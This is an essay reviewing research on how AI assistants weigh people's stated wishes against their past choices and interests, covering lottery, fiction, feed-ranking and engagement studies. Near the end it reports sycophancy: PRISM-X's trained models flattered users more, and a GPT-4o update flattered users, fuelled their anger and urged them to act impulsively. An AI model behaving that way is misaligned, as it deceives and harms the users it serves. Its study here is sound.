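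### Reasons and facts

People usually say more than which option they prefer. If the traveller says "I'd love the pasta, but I'm diabetic", the agent learns a medical fact that a ranking of meals would leave out. Suppose the salad is better for 97 per cent of diabetics, whichever meal they would rather eat. The agent can then be almost sure both that she prefers the pasta and that the salad is in her interest. This doesn't violate the inequality, which applies only when her statement depends on her interests solely through her preferences. Here it also depends on her diabetes.

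Even a plain "salad" can exceed the limit, because a person who prefers the pasta may say what she thinks she ought to have. Suppose that pasta-lovers who would be better off with the salad have often heard so from a doctor, and 60 per cent of them say "salad", while only 10 per cent of the other pasta-lovers do. The overall share of pasta-lovers who say "salad" is still 40 per cent, so the agent's belief about her preference rises to 69 per cent, as before. But its belief about her interest rises to 83 per cent, which is higher than it would be if the agent knew her preference for certain.

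A reason can also show how far a stated preference extends. In *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a user tells an assistant that broadcasting a live location feels uncomfortable, and wants another way to keep family updated. A service that sends a location pin on arrival would fit that request, but it would also build up a log of the user's movements. Someone worried about privacy would presumably dislike the log, while someone who only wanted to save the phone's battery would be happy with the pin. The user gives no reason, so the assistant has to guess and could be wrong. Li and colleagues describe the underlying concern as privacy in one passage, and in another as a wish for autonomy and control over one's own story, "beyond mere privacy".

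A stated preference can be true but leave out something an AI assistant needs to know. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two people, Nate and Kate, choosing between a fashionable restaurant that takes no reservations and a mediocre one that does. Both value dinner at the fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at the mediocre one, and both think they have a 50 per cent chance of getting a table there. The gamble is worth more on average, and Nate takes it. Kate would rather be safe, so she books the mediocre restaurant. An assistant that knew only their rankings and the odds would treat them alike. One could reply that Kate values reliability and that her ranking should have included it. Either way, she has to tell the assistant, or it has to infer this from what she does.

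### Why people misreport what they prefer

In the meal example, all the error came from a wish to look respectable, but people also make honest mistakes about themselves. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position had affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it.

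In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Such pairs raised the frequency of the related answer, here the brand Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent on average. The students said they chose Tide because it was the best-known brand, or because their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by applying a theory about what usually leads to such choices, not by observing its causes. Their explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

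Both experiments concern the causes of a choice, and people can be wrong about those causes while knowing what they like. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they mostly picked situations where they expected people to be mistaken. More ordinary choices give a better picture of self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed in nine attributes. The participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices.

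The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in one of films, where 1 would be a perfect match. A group of 147 decision scientists and others in the field had predicted 0.44 for homes. Other people who saw all of someone's choices, and earned a bonus for accuracy, reported that person's weights less accurately than the person did. This suggests that people know something about their own choices that they don't learn from watching themselves.

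These results don't contradict the stockings experiment. Size and kitchen quality are plausible reasons for choosing a home, and participants saw them listed on the screen, whereas few people would think of an item's position on a table as a reason for choosing it. About half the participants in the studies of homes also relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, although the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without those participants. Accuracy varied from almost perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics that Morris and colleagues measured predicted who would do well. An agent would therefore struggle to tell in advance whose self-reports to trust. The study also can't show that self-reports are better evidence than choices, because Morris and colleagues used choices to judge the reports' accuracy.

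The person may also have had no preference until someone asked. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes an experiment in a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each is worth 9 chips on average, and players chose the two about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer bet asked more for the riskier one.

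Slovic's explanation is that people answer the two questions differently. To set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. To choose, they pay more attention to the chance of winning. Economists mostly failed to remove the inconsistency by offering stronger incentives, though it did disappear in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties.

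The same thing happens without gambling. In another experiment that Slovic describes, 41 per cent of people chose cleaner air over a computer upgrade but put a higher price on the upgrade. Slovic suggests that choosing makes people look for reasons, and that there are "more noble reasons" for preferring clean air.

An agent that asks the traveller which ticket she wants may therefore get a different answer from one that asks what an hour of waiting is worth to her. If she forms her preference while answering, the error rates in the meal example no longer have a clear meaning, because she had no earlier preference to misreport. Slovic applies this view to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs or surgery, but someone who flies every week probably knows whether she likes the aisle seat.

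People also misreport facts they know. Researchers who checked survey answers against official records found that people overreported voting and having a library card, and underreported bankruptcy. *Sensitive questions in surveys*, a review of such work, concluded that misreporting on sensitive topics is common and depends largely on the situation, including whether the person has anything embarrassing to report and how the survey is designed. But an earlier review, *Response errors in sensitive topics surveys* (Marquis, Duan and colleagues, 1981), concluded that errors on sensitive topics roughly cancel out on average, although individual answers are very unreliable.

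An agent needs to know in which direction people tend to misreport their preferences. In the meal example, 25 of the 100 travellers misreport, 20 of them towards the salad. If 25 per cent of those who prefer each meal misreported instead, the agent would be 75 per cent sure of a traveller's preference whichever meal she named. "Salad" would then be better evidence than before, and "pasta" worse, although the number of false answers would be the same.

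### Instructions and descriptions

A person who wants help can tell an agent what to do or what they care about. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares the two in a game about picking mushrooms. An *instruction* names a mushroom to pick, and a *description* gives the value of one feature, such as −2 points for being blue. The mushrooms come in three colours and three textures, which makes nine kinds, and each patch contains three different kinds.

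The speaker can see the first patch but not the later ones. If the listener is going to pick *H* mushrooms, one from each patch, then the value of an utterance per mushroom is:

value = (1/*H*) × reward in the visible patch + (1 − 1/*H*) × average reward in an unknown patch

When *H* is 1, only the visible patch counts, so the speaker can do no better than name the best mushroom in it. As *H* grows, the unknown patches matter more, and descriptions become more useful than instructions because they apply to more of the possible patches. A given mushroom appears in only 28 of the 84 possible patches, and in the other 56 a listener who follows the instruction literally has to pick at random. A description of a colour helps to separate the mushrooms in 63 patches, since the other 21 contain either no mushrooms of that colour or only mushrooms of that colour.

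Sumers and colleagues then asked 99 people to advise 28 imaginary tourists each, using menus of instructions and descriptions. The participants mostly gave instructions to tourists who would visit only the visible patch, and descriptions to those who would go on to other patches. The type of utterance is therefore a clue to how far ahead the speaker is thinking. One simulated listener used this clue, reasoning about the speaker much as inverse reward design does about a designer. It earned an average of 0.94 points per mushroom in new patches, compared with 0.79 for a listener that took every utterance literally.

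The traveller's command "book the $1,050 ticket" tells the agent what to do for one trip. If she was choosing between that ticket and the $900 one, the agent also learns that she values avoiding an hour's wait at more than about $9.40. If she said "An hour in a terminal is worth $20 to me", that would help the agent compare tickets on any route. But that statement doesn't authorise a payment, so the agent may still need an instruction before it buys anything.

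The experimenters had taught participants in the mushroom game what each feature was worth, whereas the traveller has to work out her own values. Participants also tended to choose true descriptions even when an exaggerated one would have earned the tourist more. The traveller may be just as honest about what she cares about and still get the number wrong.

### Broad priorities and concrete requests

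*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined what people's descriptions of their preferences predict. It used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, in which 1,396 people first rated how important various qualities of an AI system's answers were to them. Chen and colleagues analysed seven of these qualities, such as being factual and informative, creative, or safe. Each person then had several conversations, usually six. At the start of each, up to four models answered the same message and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100, giving 29,347 ratings of answers from 21 models.

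If people know what they want, those who put factual answers high on their list should give extra points to factual answers. To test this, Chen and colleagues measured how factual each answer was in three ways, and did the same for the other six qualities. The right-hand column below shows, on average across all seven qualities, how many extra points an answer earned for scoring one standard deviation higher on the measure when the rater placed that quality one standard deviation higher among their priorities.

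| Kind of measure | Example for "factual and informative" | Extra points |
|---|---|---|
| One feature of the text | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.08 |
| A blend of twelve features | The mix that best predicted how factual people found answers | 0.42 |
| Other people's perceptions | How factual other participants found the model that wrote the answer | 0.93 |

The first figure is indistinguishable from zero, so on that measure people's stated priorities appear unrelated to what they reward. On the third measure, the same priorities and ratings show a clear connection, although it is small on a 100-point scale.

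People's broad priorities predicted even less about their preferences for concrete features that the survey hadn't mentioned. Length had the strongest effect of these features. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals earned 5.56 extra points, after allowing for the other features and for which model wrote it. People's relative priorities did not predict who cared most about length. This makes sense if length affects how people perceive other qualities. Participants found longer answers more factual and informative, so someone who asks for informative answers may reward length without thinking about it.

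Requests about length were more useful. Participants could write comments after each conversation, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave less weight to length in their ratings. Chen and colleagues estimate that a person who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would have a weight about six points lower than someone who never mentioned length, which would roughly cancel the average reward for length. The link held when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, so people were not merely describing ratings they had just given. The size of the effect is uncertain because the automatic search found only about a fifth of such requests, and about a quarter of those it flagged were false positives.

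A request for shorter answers refers to the feature the researchers counted, whereas "factual and informative" refers to an impression that readers form from many features. This mismatch between words and measures is one of four explanations Chen and colleagues consider for the weak link between priorities and ratings. It fits the rise from 0.08 to 0.93 as the measures get closer to what readers perceive. But when the researchers compared all three measures together, they could not reliably distinguish the middle one from either of the others.

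Poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the link would then have stayed weak on every measure. The participants' stated reasons for their choices also closely matched how they perceived the answers, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they gave both reports at the same time and in similar words.

The third measure wasn't just reflecting which models were good in general, because the link disappeared when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the wrong quality, for example creativity with perceived safety. It is harder to dismiss the possibility that the third measure did better only because it averages many people's opinions and so contains less noise. The blend of text features also predicted people's perceptions poorly, so a more accurate blend might have matched the third measure.

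The reward for length also depended on context. It was higher after long messages and in conversations about controversial topics, which a single rating of importance can't capture. The evidence best supports a combination of mismatch, noise and context. To separate them, researchers would need to ask the same people broad and concrete questions about the same quality, then vary that quality directly.

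Chen and colleagues also tested whether any of this information helps predict a person's choices. They started with a *pooled model*, which is fitted to many people's data and does not adjust for the individual. Given two answers that a new person had rated differently, the model picked the higher-rated one 65.8 per cent of the time. The researchers then added different kinds of information about that person.

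| Added to the pooled model | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stated priorities, linked to text features | −0.23 |
| Stated priorities, linked to other people's perceptions | +0.02 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| How the person weighted text features in other conversations | −0.02 |
| Comments such as requests for shorter answers | +0.13 |
| No personal information, but a better pooled model | +1.11 |

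Among the kinds of personal information, only the comments produced a gain that Chen and colleagues could distinguish from zero, and they did not correct for having tried twelve additions. A better model of people in general helped more than eight times as much as the comments did. Past ratings predicted which answer a person would prefer no better than stated priorities did, though they improved predictions of the scores.

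Chen and colleagues did find stable differences between participants, especially in how much they rewarded length. But when they estimated a person's weights separately from two halves of that person's conversations, the two estimates were almost unrelated. Their simulations show that six conversations per person would be expected to produce this result even if the differences are real. The median answer in the dataset was 57 words long, so a taste for longer answers in 2023 may not carry over to models that write several pages. An assistant that someone uses every day would soon have a much longer record, but we can't tell from the study how long it would need to be before personal information made a real difference.

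## Experiments that compare stated wishes with past choices

An assistant with a long record of someone's choices could rely on that record, on what the person tells it, or on both. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the first two directly. Their example is a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, but their experiment used lotteries, where an agent's predictions are easy to score.

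### Thirteen lotteries and a prompt

American adults recruited online chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. A pair might offer $30 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $40 (these amounts are invented). Each person then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose between lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices. Later they made 13 more choices between similar lotteries.

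Ellis and Huang gave Claude Opus 4.5 either a participant's 13 old choices or the participant's prompt, and had it predict the new choices. A participant's bonus could depend on what either agent picked, so participants had a financial reason to write a useful prompt. Of the 296 people who finished, they dropped six who wrote nothing about their preferences in their prompts and 23 who had pasted text in, which left 267.

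| Basis of the prediction | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The choices outperformed the prompts by a small but statistically clear margin of less than half a choice in thirteen. They did so on both easy and hard questions.

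Two choices were enough for an agent to do as well as it did with a prompt, provided they came from the harder questions. Choices on easy questions, where one lottery was clearly better, were less informative. The economic model in the last row assumes a fixed attitude to risk and the noisy-choice rule. Claude did about as well as this model, so it probably missed little in the record.

Six of the thirteen questions tested for a kind of inconsistency that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people choose a guaranteed $30 over an 80 per cent chance of $40, yet prefer a 20 per cent chance of $40 to a 25 per cent chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under the standard theory of rational choice nobody should switch. If someone who switches writes "I go for the safer option", they describe their first choice correctly and their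 second wrongly, while the record of their choices contains both.

Among people who showed none of these inconsistencies, accuracy was about 1 point higher from choices than from prompts, a gap indistinguishable from zero. Each additional inconsistency was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points from prompts and 2.6 points from choices. For people with the maximum of four, the gap is therefore roughly 7 points.

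Participants also decided whether an agent should use their choices or their prompt to make a further set of decisions for them. Among those for whom one source worked better than the other, 56 per cent picked the better one, which is not distinguishable from chance. Most (82 per cent) picked an agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the mistakes came mainly from wrong expectations. But with only 13 test choices per person, luck partly determined which agent did better, and participants could not have predicted that. The small number of test choices is also a reason for caution about the finding that choices worked better for 46 per cent of people and prompts for 28 per cent.

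### Why the prompts did worse

Participants' prompts averaged 239 characters, or two or three sentences, while Claude's averaged 1,546 and did about as well as the choices themselves. The human prompts used "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude's, which used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as the human ones. Ellis and Huang conclude that people mostly had trouble putting their preferences into words.

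That may be right, but Claude wrote its prompts from the same 13 choices, so they are choice data in another form. They show that a page of text can contain the same information as the choices, but not that the participants knew these things about themselves and failed to write them down. Models also differ in how well they describe choices. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, the prompts it wrote reached only 71 per cent, no better than the participants' own. With Claude's prompts, GPT-5.4 reached 74 per cent.

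Ellis and Huang's other evidence is that the gap between the two agents was smaller for people whose prompts resembled Claude's. This link is weak, because resemblance accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in the gap.

Other work suggests that people find it hard to instruct agents. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) describes a marketplace where people wrote instructions for AI agents that bargained on their behalf. The results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves, and depended heavily on who wrote the instructions. The paper calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and finds that it varies considerably from person to person.

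Some people may have no preference to write down yet. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features, such as neckline and material. They could answer at once, or ask for examples or an explanation first. All 25 asked for help with at least one feature. They could state a preference 85 per cent of the time after seeing examples and 75 per cent of the time after an explanation. This fits Slovic's view that people often form preferences while answering, and it means a longer text box would not have helped. The lottery players were better able to state their preferences because they had just worked through 13 examples.

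An agent can also interview people so that they don't have to write out what they want. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude asked 69 employees what they wanted to buy and sell and what they would pay. Each person's answers shaped the prompt for the agent that traded for them.

### What counts as a correct prediction

Ellis and Huang scored both agents by what people chose later, which may favour the record of choices, partly because the new lotteries were much like the old ones. Two were old lotteries with ten times the money. A written description can apply to situations unlike any in the record, as descriptions did in the mushroom game, but this experiment did little to test that.

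A later choice can be a mistake. Suppose a participant writes that she wants the higher average payment, but keeps taking the lottery with the biggest prize because it catches her eye. An agent given her past choices will predict this and score well, while the agent given her prompt will score badly, even though she might be more grateful for its choice.

The result about inconsistent choosers is hard to interpret for the same reason. Using past choices had the clearest advantage among people who broke the standard rules of rational choice. The agent given their choices served them better if they really do care about certainty in a way the standard theory ignores, but if they were making errors, it just reproduced those errors more accurately. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that observing more lottery choices could not show which explanation is right.

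Ellis and Huang sensibly didn't tell participants that their later choices would be used to score the agents, so nobody had a reason to choose in line with their own prompt. They also acknowledge that a person's true preferences are harder to identify when temptation or a wish to look good makes what they say differ from what they choose.

That difficulty mostly doesn't arise with lotteries. They differ only in amounts of money and the chances of winning it, few people are embarrassed by which ones they prefer, and more money is usually both what a person wants and in their interest. An agent booking flights has to account for sleep, visas and an evening with friends, so a 3-point lead on lotteries is weak evidence of how the two sources would compare for flights.

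### Research reports and fiction

In *DRACULA*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) studied a task with many more dimensions. Over five weeks, 19 computer scientists put questions to a system that searches the scientific literature and writes reports. Before writing each report, the system proposed actions such as "Add a section on datasets", and the scientists ticked the ones they wanted. They made 8,103 of these decisions. Each scientist also wrote five rules describing an ideal system.

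In a follow-up, 18 of them wrote ten new questions each. For every question, the language model GPT-4.1 proposed four actions from each of four starting points, and the researchers again ticked the ones they wanted.

| What GPT-4.1 had besides the question | Proposals selected |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.7% |
| Research papers reflecting the user's interests | 68.2% |
| The user's five rules | 74.1% |
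| The user's past questions and selections | 85.7% |

Past selections beat the rules by nearly 12 points, a much larger gap than in the lottery experiment. But the comparison is uneven, because five general rules contain far less information than a series of worked examples, which also show what a good proposal looks like, whoever it is for. The rules did worse than no personal information. Perhaps GPT-4.1 followed them too closely when they had little to do with the question. Researchers had similarly complained that proposals based on their papers sometimes forced a connection to their own work.

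Suggestions based on past choices beat those made with no information by only 4 points, and the margins of error overlap. Still, the two sets had only about 12 per cent in common, so the past choices led GPT-4.1 to make different suggestions that people liked at least as well.

A second test by Balepur and colleagues separates the effect of a person's own past choices from the effect of having examples at all. GPT-5 predicted which proposals each researcher had ticked in the original study, on a score where 1 is perfect and random guessing earned 0.50. It scored 0.68 when given the researcher's own past selections and 0.60 when given the same number of examples drawn from all the researchers, so the record does contain information specific to the person. It also scored 0.60 with the researchers' own rules, and 0.63 with rules that GPT inferred from their selections. These last two scores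 are too close to separate, but the order is the same as for lotteries, with the record first, the model's description second and the person's own description last.

Records also go out of date. Five months later, 18 of the researchers returned to four of their old questions and selected from the proposals again. Their new selections predicted their old ones with a score of 0.67, about as well as GPT-5 did on the same questions. Individual scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.95. Some of the changes had good reasons. One researcher had wanted a report on fall detection to open with definitions for its intended audience, but later dropped the request on the grounds that "I already know what a fall is."

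In fiction, past choices have no clear lead over stated wishes. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 60 readers about their habits and tastes, then had each choose between 100 pairs of passages, mostly about 150 words long. Its best model trained on 90 of a reader's choices and predicted the other ten with 75.8 per cent accuracy. This appears far better than any result based on the survey.

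The 75.8 per cent is inflated, however, because Chung and colleagues trained for ten rounds and kept the round that did best on the test choices. With only ten test choices, a program that guessed at random afresh in each round would average about 74 per cent on its best round. Real training rounds resemble one another, so the inflation must have been smaller than in this example, but the 75.8 per cent can't be compared with results obtained without such picking.

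Among the methods that avoided it, a language model was right 61.4 per cent of the time, whether it was given a profile of the reader drawn from 90 choices or only the survey answers and some demographic details. A simple statistical model fitted to the 90 choices was right about 62 per cent of the time.

With five past choices and no survey, language models reached only about 56 per cent. So the survey was more informative than five choices about fiction, whereas two choices about lotteries were as informative as a prompt. The difference probably comes from the subject. One well-placed choice between lotteries reveals a lot about someone's attitude to risk, which also applies to the next lottery. But two passages of fiction differ in many ways, and a reader's choice between them doesn't show which difference mattered. The survey may also have been easier to answer well than a blank prompt,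 because it asked about specific qualities, such as rich characters or a gripping plot.

### How much comes from knowing people in general

In all these experiments, a model with no information about the individual achieves much of the improvement over guessing. Random guessing would predict half of the lottery choices. Claude predicted 65 per cent without any personal information, so general knowledge accounted for 15 of the 24 points by which the best agent beat guessing. Adding the prompt raised accuracy by 6 points, and adding the past choices instead raised it by 9. These gains may overstate the value of personal information, because Claude had no data on how other people chose between these particular lotteries. A model fitted to the other participants' pooled choices might have predicted more than 65 per cent.

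For fiction, the personal share looks smaller still. Three readers judged each pair of passages, and a language model given no information about them predicted the majority's choice about 68 per cent of the time. Its accuracy for a single reader can be roughly estimated from the agreement score that Chung and colleagues report. That score implies that any two readers picked the same passage about 57 per cent of the time, so a given reader would be in the majority nearly four times in five. If the model's errors are spread evenly, it would then match a single reader about 60 per cent of the time. On that estimate, surveys and past choices each add a percentage point or two.

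A larger experiment tested whether people notice the difference. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 participants from PRISM, the 2023 dataset of ratings that Chen and colleagues analysed. Two years later, these participants talked with four versions of a language model without knowing which was which. They picked the best answer to their opening message, then rated each version out of 100 after a longer conversation.

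| Version of the model | Picked first | Rating compared with the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's old ratings, with an adjustment for the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's old ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – |
| Prompted with a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on the whole group. Adjusting for the individual added about 1.5 points to the rating, and its lead in first picks was borderline statistically significant. Chen and colleagues found much the same when predicting choices from the original ratings. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the group model may have done so well because people came back with the same topics and style as before, in which case a model trained on their old conversations would already suit them to some extent.

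The last row is not a fair test of stated preferences. The prompt contained only demographic facts for half the participants, and for the other half it also included a summary that mixed the user's own description of what they wanted with their past ratings. The model was also small by current standards, and its prompted version gave shorter answers, which people liked less. After Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the prompted version's disadvantage in picks and rankings was no longer distinguishable from zero.

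*PRISM-X* does provide evidence that statements last, which is one point in their favour. When participants were shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI system should behave, 92 per cent agreed that it still reflected their preferences, and fewer than half chose to edit it. By contrast, the researchers in *DRACULA* often reversed their selections within five months. But a broad statement is easy to keep agreeing with, and it can remain true for years partly because it is too broad to predict any particular choice.

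People also preferred methods that rely on their explicit judgements, such as stating preferences or rating answers. They rated these methods 74 out of 100 for acceptability, against 53 for methods that infer what they want from sources such as chat history and demographics. This seems closer to an objection to being watched than a preference for stated wishes over choices, because ratings of answers count as choices in these experiments.

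Satisfying people's preferences more accurately may not do them good. The two trained versions flattered users more and acted more like friends, and users gave higher ratings for both behaviors. Kirk and colleagues warn that these behaviors could be harmful over months or years, which an experiment lasting under an hour could not measure. Lottery choices don't raise this worry, which is another reason to be careful about extending results from them.

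### When the prompt and the record disagree

Claude's two predictions in the lottery experiment, one from the prompt and one from the choices, differed in 25 per cent of cases. Each question had only two answers, so when the predictions differed, exactly one was right. Predictions from the choices were right 3 percentage points more often overall. This lead must come entirely from the cases where the predictions differed, so the prediction from the choices was right in about 56 per cent of those cases and the one from the prompt in about 44 per cent. Where the two predictions agreed, they were right about 80 per cent of the time.

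Ellis and Huang then gave an agent both the prompt and the choices. When these conflicted, Claude followed the prompt 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 per cent. Ellis and Huang suggest that training explains the difference, because Anthropic trains its models on written principles that give priority to a user's stated goals, while OpenAI relies on human ratings. This is a conjecture, since they did not vary the training and the two models differ in many other ways. Each percentage also covers only that model's own conflicts, so the two models were not deciding the same cases.

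Other models also rely heavily on what people say. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, used records of 42 students playing a game in which they chose whether to cooperate with an AI opponent or exploit it. The students could talk to the opponent before each move. Eight language models later predicted the moves, with and without the conversation. When a student announced a move they had not yet made in that game, reading the announcement raised the models' average estimate of the chance that the student would make it from 13 to 69 per cent. The students kept their word 40 per cent of the time.

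On rounds where a student had announced a move, this error did not show in overall accuracy, which rose from 73 to 74 per cent when the models read the conversation. Accuracy rose from 76 to 95 per cent when students kept their word but fell from 65 to 17 per cent when they broke it. Zhang and colleagues recommend judging a statement in light of what the speaker has done before.

The students had a reason to bluff, since a promise to cooperate might persuade the opponent to do the same. People writing prompts for their own agents have no such reason, so announcements in the game are probably less reliable than prompts. Yet Claude, too, followed the prompts more often than their accuracy justified. That is a mistake when predicting the next choice, but it may not be one when acting for someone, because the participants wrote their prompts to tell the agent what to do.

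## Acting when commands, choices and interests disagree

People sometimes instruct an agent because they don't like what they keep choosing. Suppose a man who gets up at six asks the AI assistant on his phone to help him stop scrolling through social media late at night. It sends him reminders, but he ignores them, scrolls until half past twelve most nights and sleeps badly. His choices conflict with both his request and his interest in sleep. If the assistant only had to predict what he will do tonight, it should predict that he will scroll, but he asked it to help him stop.

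### Wants about wants

The man wants to watch the next video, and he also wants to stop wanting it. Philosophers call the second desire a *second-order desire*, a desire about one's own desires. His request expresses that desire, so it differs from ordinary evidence that conflicts with his behaviour. More nights of scrolling would show how strong the habit is, but he already knew about the habit when he asked for help.

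Second-order desires shouldn't always take priority. Someone whose parents taught him that novels are a waste of time may wish he didn't enjoy them, and he would be better off ignoring that wish. Perhaps the hour before midnight is the only time the man has to himself, and he made his request in a passing fit of guilt. The deciding factor in his case is his bad sleep, which is evidence about his interests regardless of which desire is second-order.

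### Why more use can mean less benefit

A guest at a party empties a bowl of potato chips while hoping that somebody will take it away. The host could conclude that he loves chips and refill the bowl. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed a refill. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to introduce a model of online platforms. They assume that the platform's only goal, like the host's, is to make people happy, so their argument doesn't depend on advertising or greed.

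The model splits each user into two selves. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the post on the screen. "System 2" looks ahead and also decides whether to open the app. After each post, system 1 moves the user straight on to the next one with probability *p*. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to continue. System 2 enjoys the posts until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − *q* after each post, and then gets nothing from the rest. Every post also takes time that the user could have spent on something else, such as sleep.

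If that time is worth 1 unit per post and a post that system 2 still enjoys is worth *v* on average, these assumptions give, for a user who finds the visit worthwhile:

posts per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − 1)/(1 − *q*) − *p*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each line comes from the posts he wants, and the second from the posts he watches after he has had enough. The platform observes only the number of posts, which rises with either *p* or *q*. His benefit rises with *q* (if *v* is more than 1) but falls with *p*. The table shows four versions of a feed, with invented numbers and *v* set at 2.

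| Version of the feed | Posts he wants | Further posts | Posts per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 0.5) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| More worthwhile (*q* = 0.944, *p* = 0.5) | 18 | 1 | 19 | 17 |
| Harder to put down (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Harder still (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 0.95) | 10 | 19 | 29 | −9 |

He spends equally long on the second and third versions, so a platform comparing session lengths would see no difference, although one version is far better for him. In the fourth version, a visit would leave him worse off. His System 2 foresees this, so he stays away, and his use drops from 19 posts a night to none. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may explain why the people who publicly delete their accounts are often the heaviest users.

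The man with the phone is like the user in the third row. His visits are still barely worth making, so he keeps opening the app, but he would gain 8 units a night if someone could restore the original feed. It therefore makes sense for him to ask for help and keep scrolling in the meantime.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because scrolling behavior alone can't show which system's preferences are the person's own, but it is reasonable for people who say they regret the time they spend. A platform could use small amounts of other data to learn which content appeals more to system 1, like chips, and which appeals more to system 2, like salad, and then decide how far to rely on engagement for each. Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that platforms should ignore engagement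 or ban everything that appeals to system 1.

### Ranking tweets by engagement and by stated wishes

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. In the company's earlier randomised experiments, people spent more time on the site with an engagement ranking than when the newest tweets came first. If time spent reveals a preference, users preferred the engagement ranking.

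Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked users what they thought of the tweets. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension covered each person's screen while it collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, then showed participants both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, participants reported what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered it political, they also answered questions about its slant and its hostility to the other side.

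| Measure | Engagement ranking compared with newest first, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anxiety expressed | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed | +0.22 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |

GPT-4's judgments of the tweets showed a similar pattern, so the participants weren't just reading anger into them. The participants did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement ranking had picked, so for political content, what kept people on the site differed from what they said they wanted.

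The effect on readers' moods was more mixed. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms keep the designs that bring users back. People instead reported more of all four emotions, which makes the ranking harder to condemn than if it had only made them miserable.

The researchers also worked out what each person would have seen if Twitter had ranked the collected tweets by how much that person said they valued them. This third feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile to the other side, but it may also have contained more tweets that agreed with the user's existing views. If people benefit from hearing opposing opinions, ranking by stated wishes could also depart from their interests, though in a different way.

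This last comparison was exploratory. The third feed could only reorder tweets that one of the two existing rankings had already selected, and nobody used it day after day. People rating tweets one at a time in a survey may also give more respectable answers than they would at midnight. But the respectable answer is often the considered one too, and the man who wants to stop scrolling would probably be glad to have his feed ranked by what he says at nine in the evening.

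### The GPT-4o rollback

AI assistants can produce the same conflict without a feed. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

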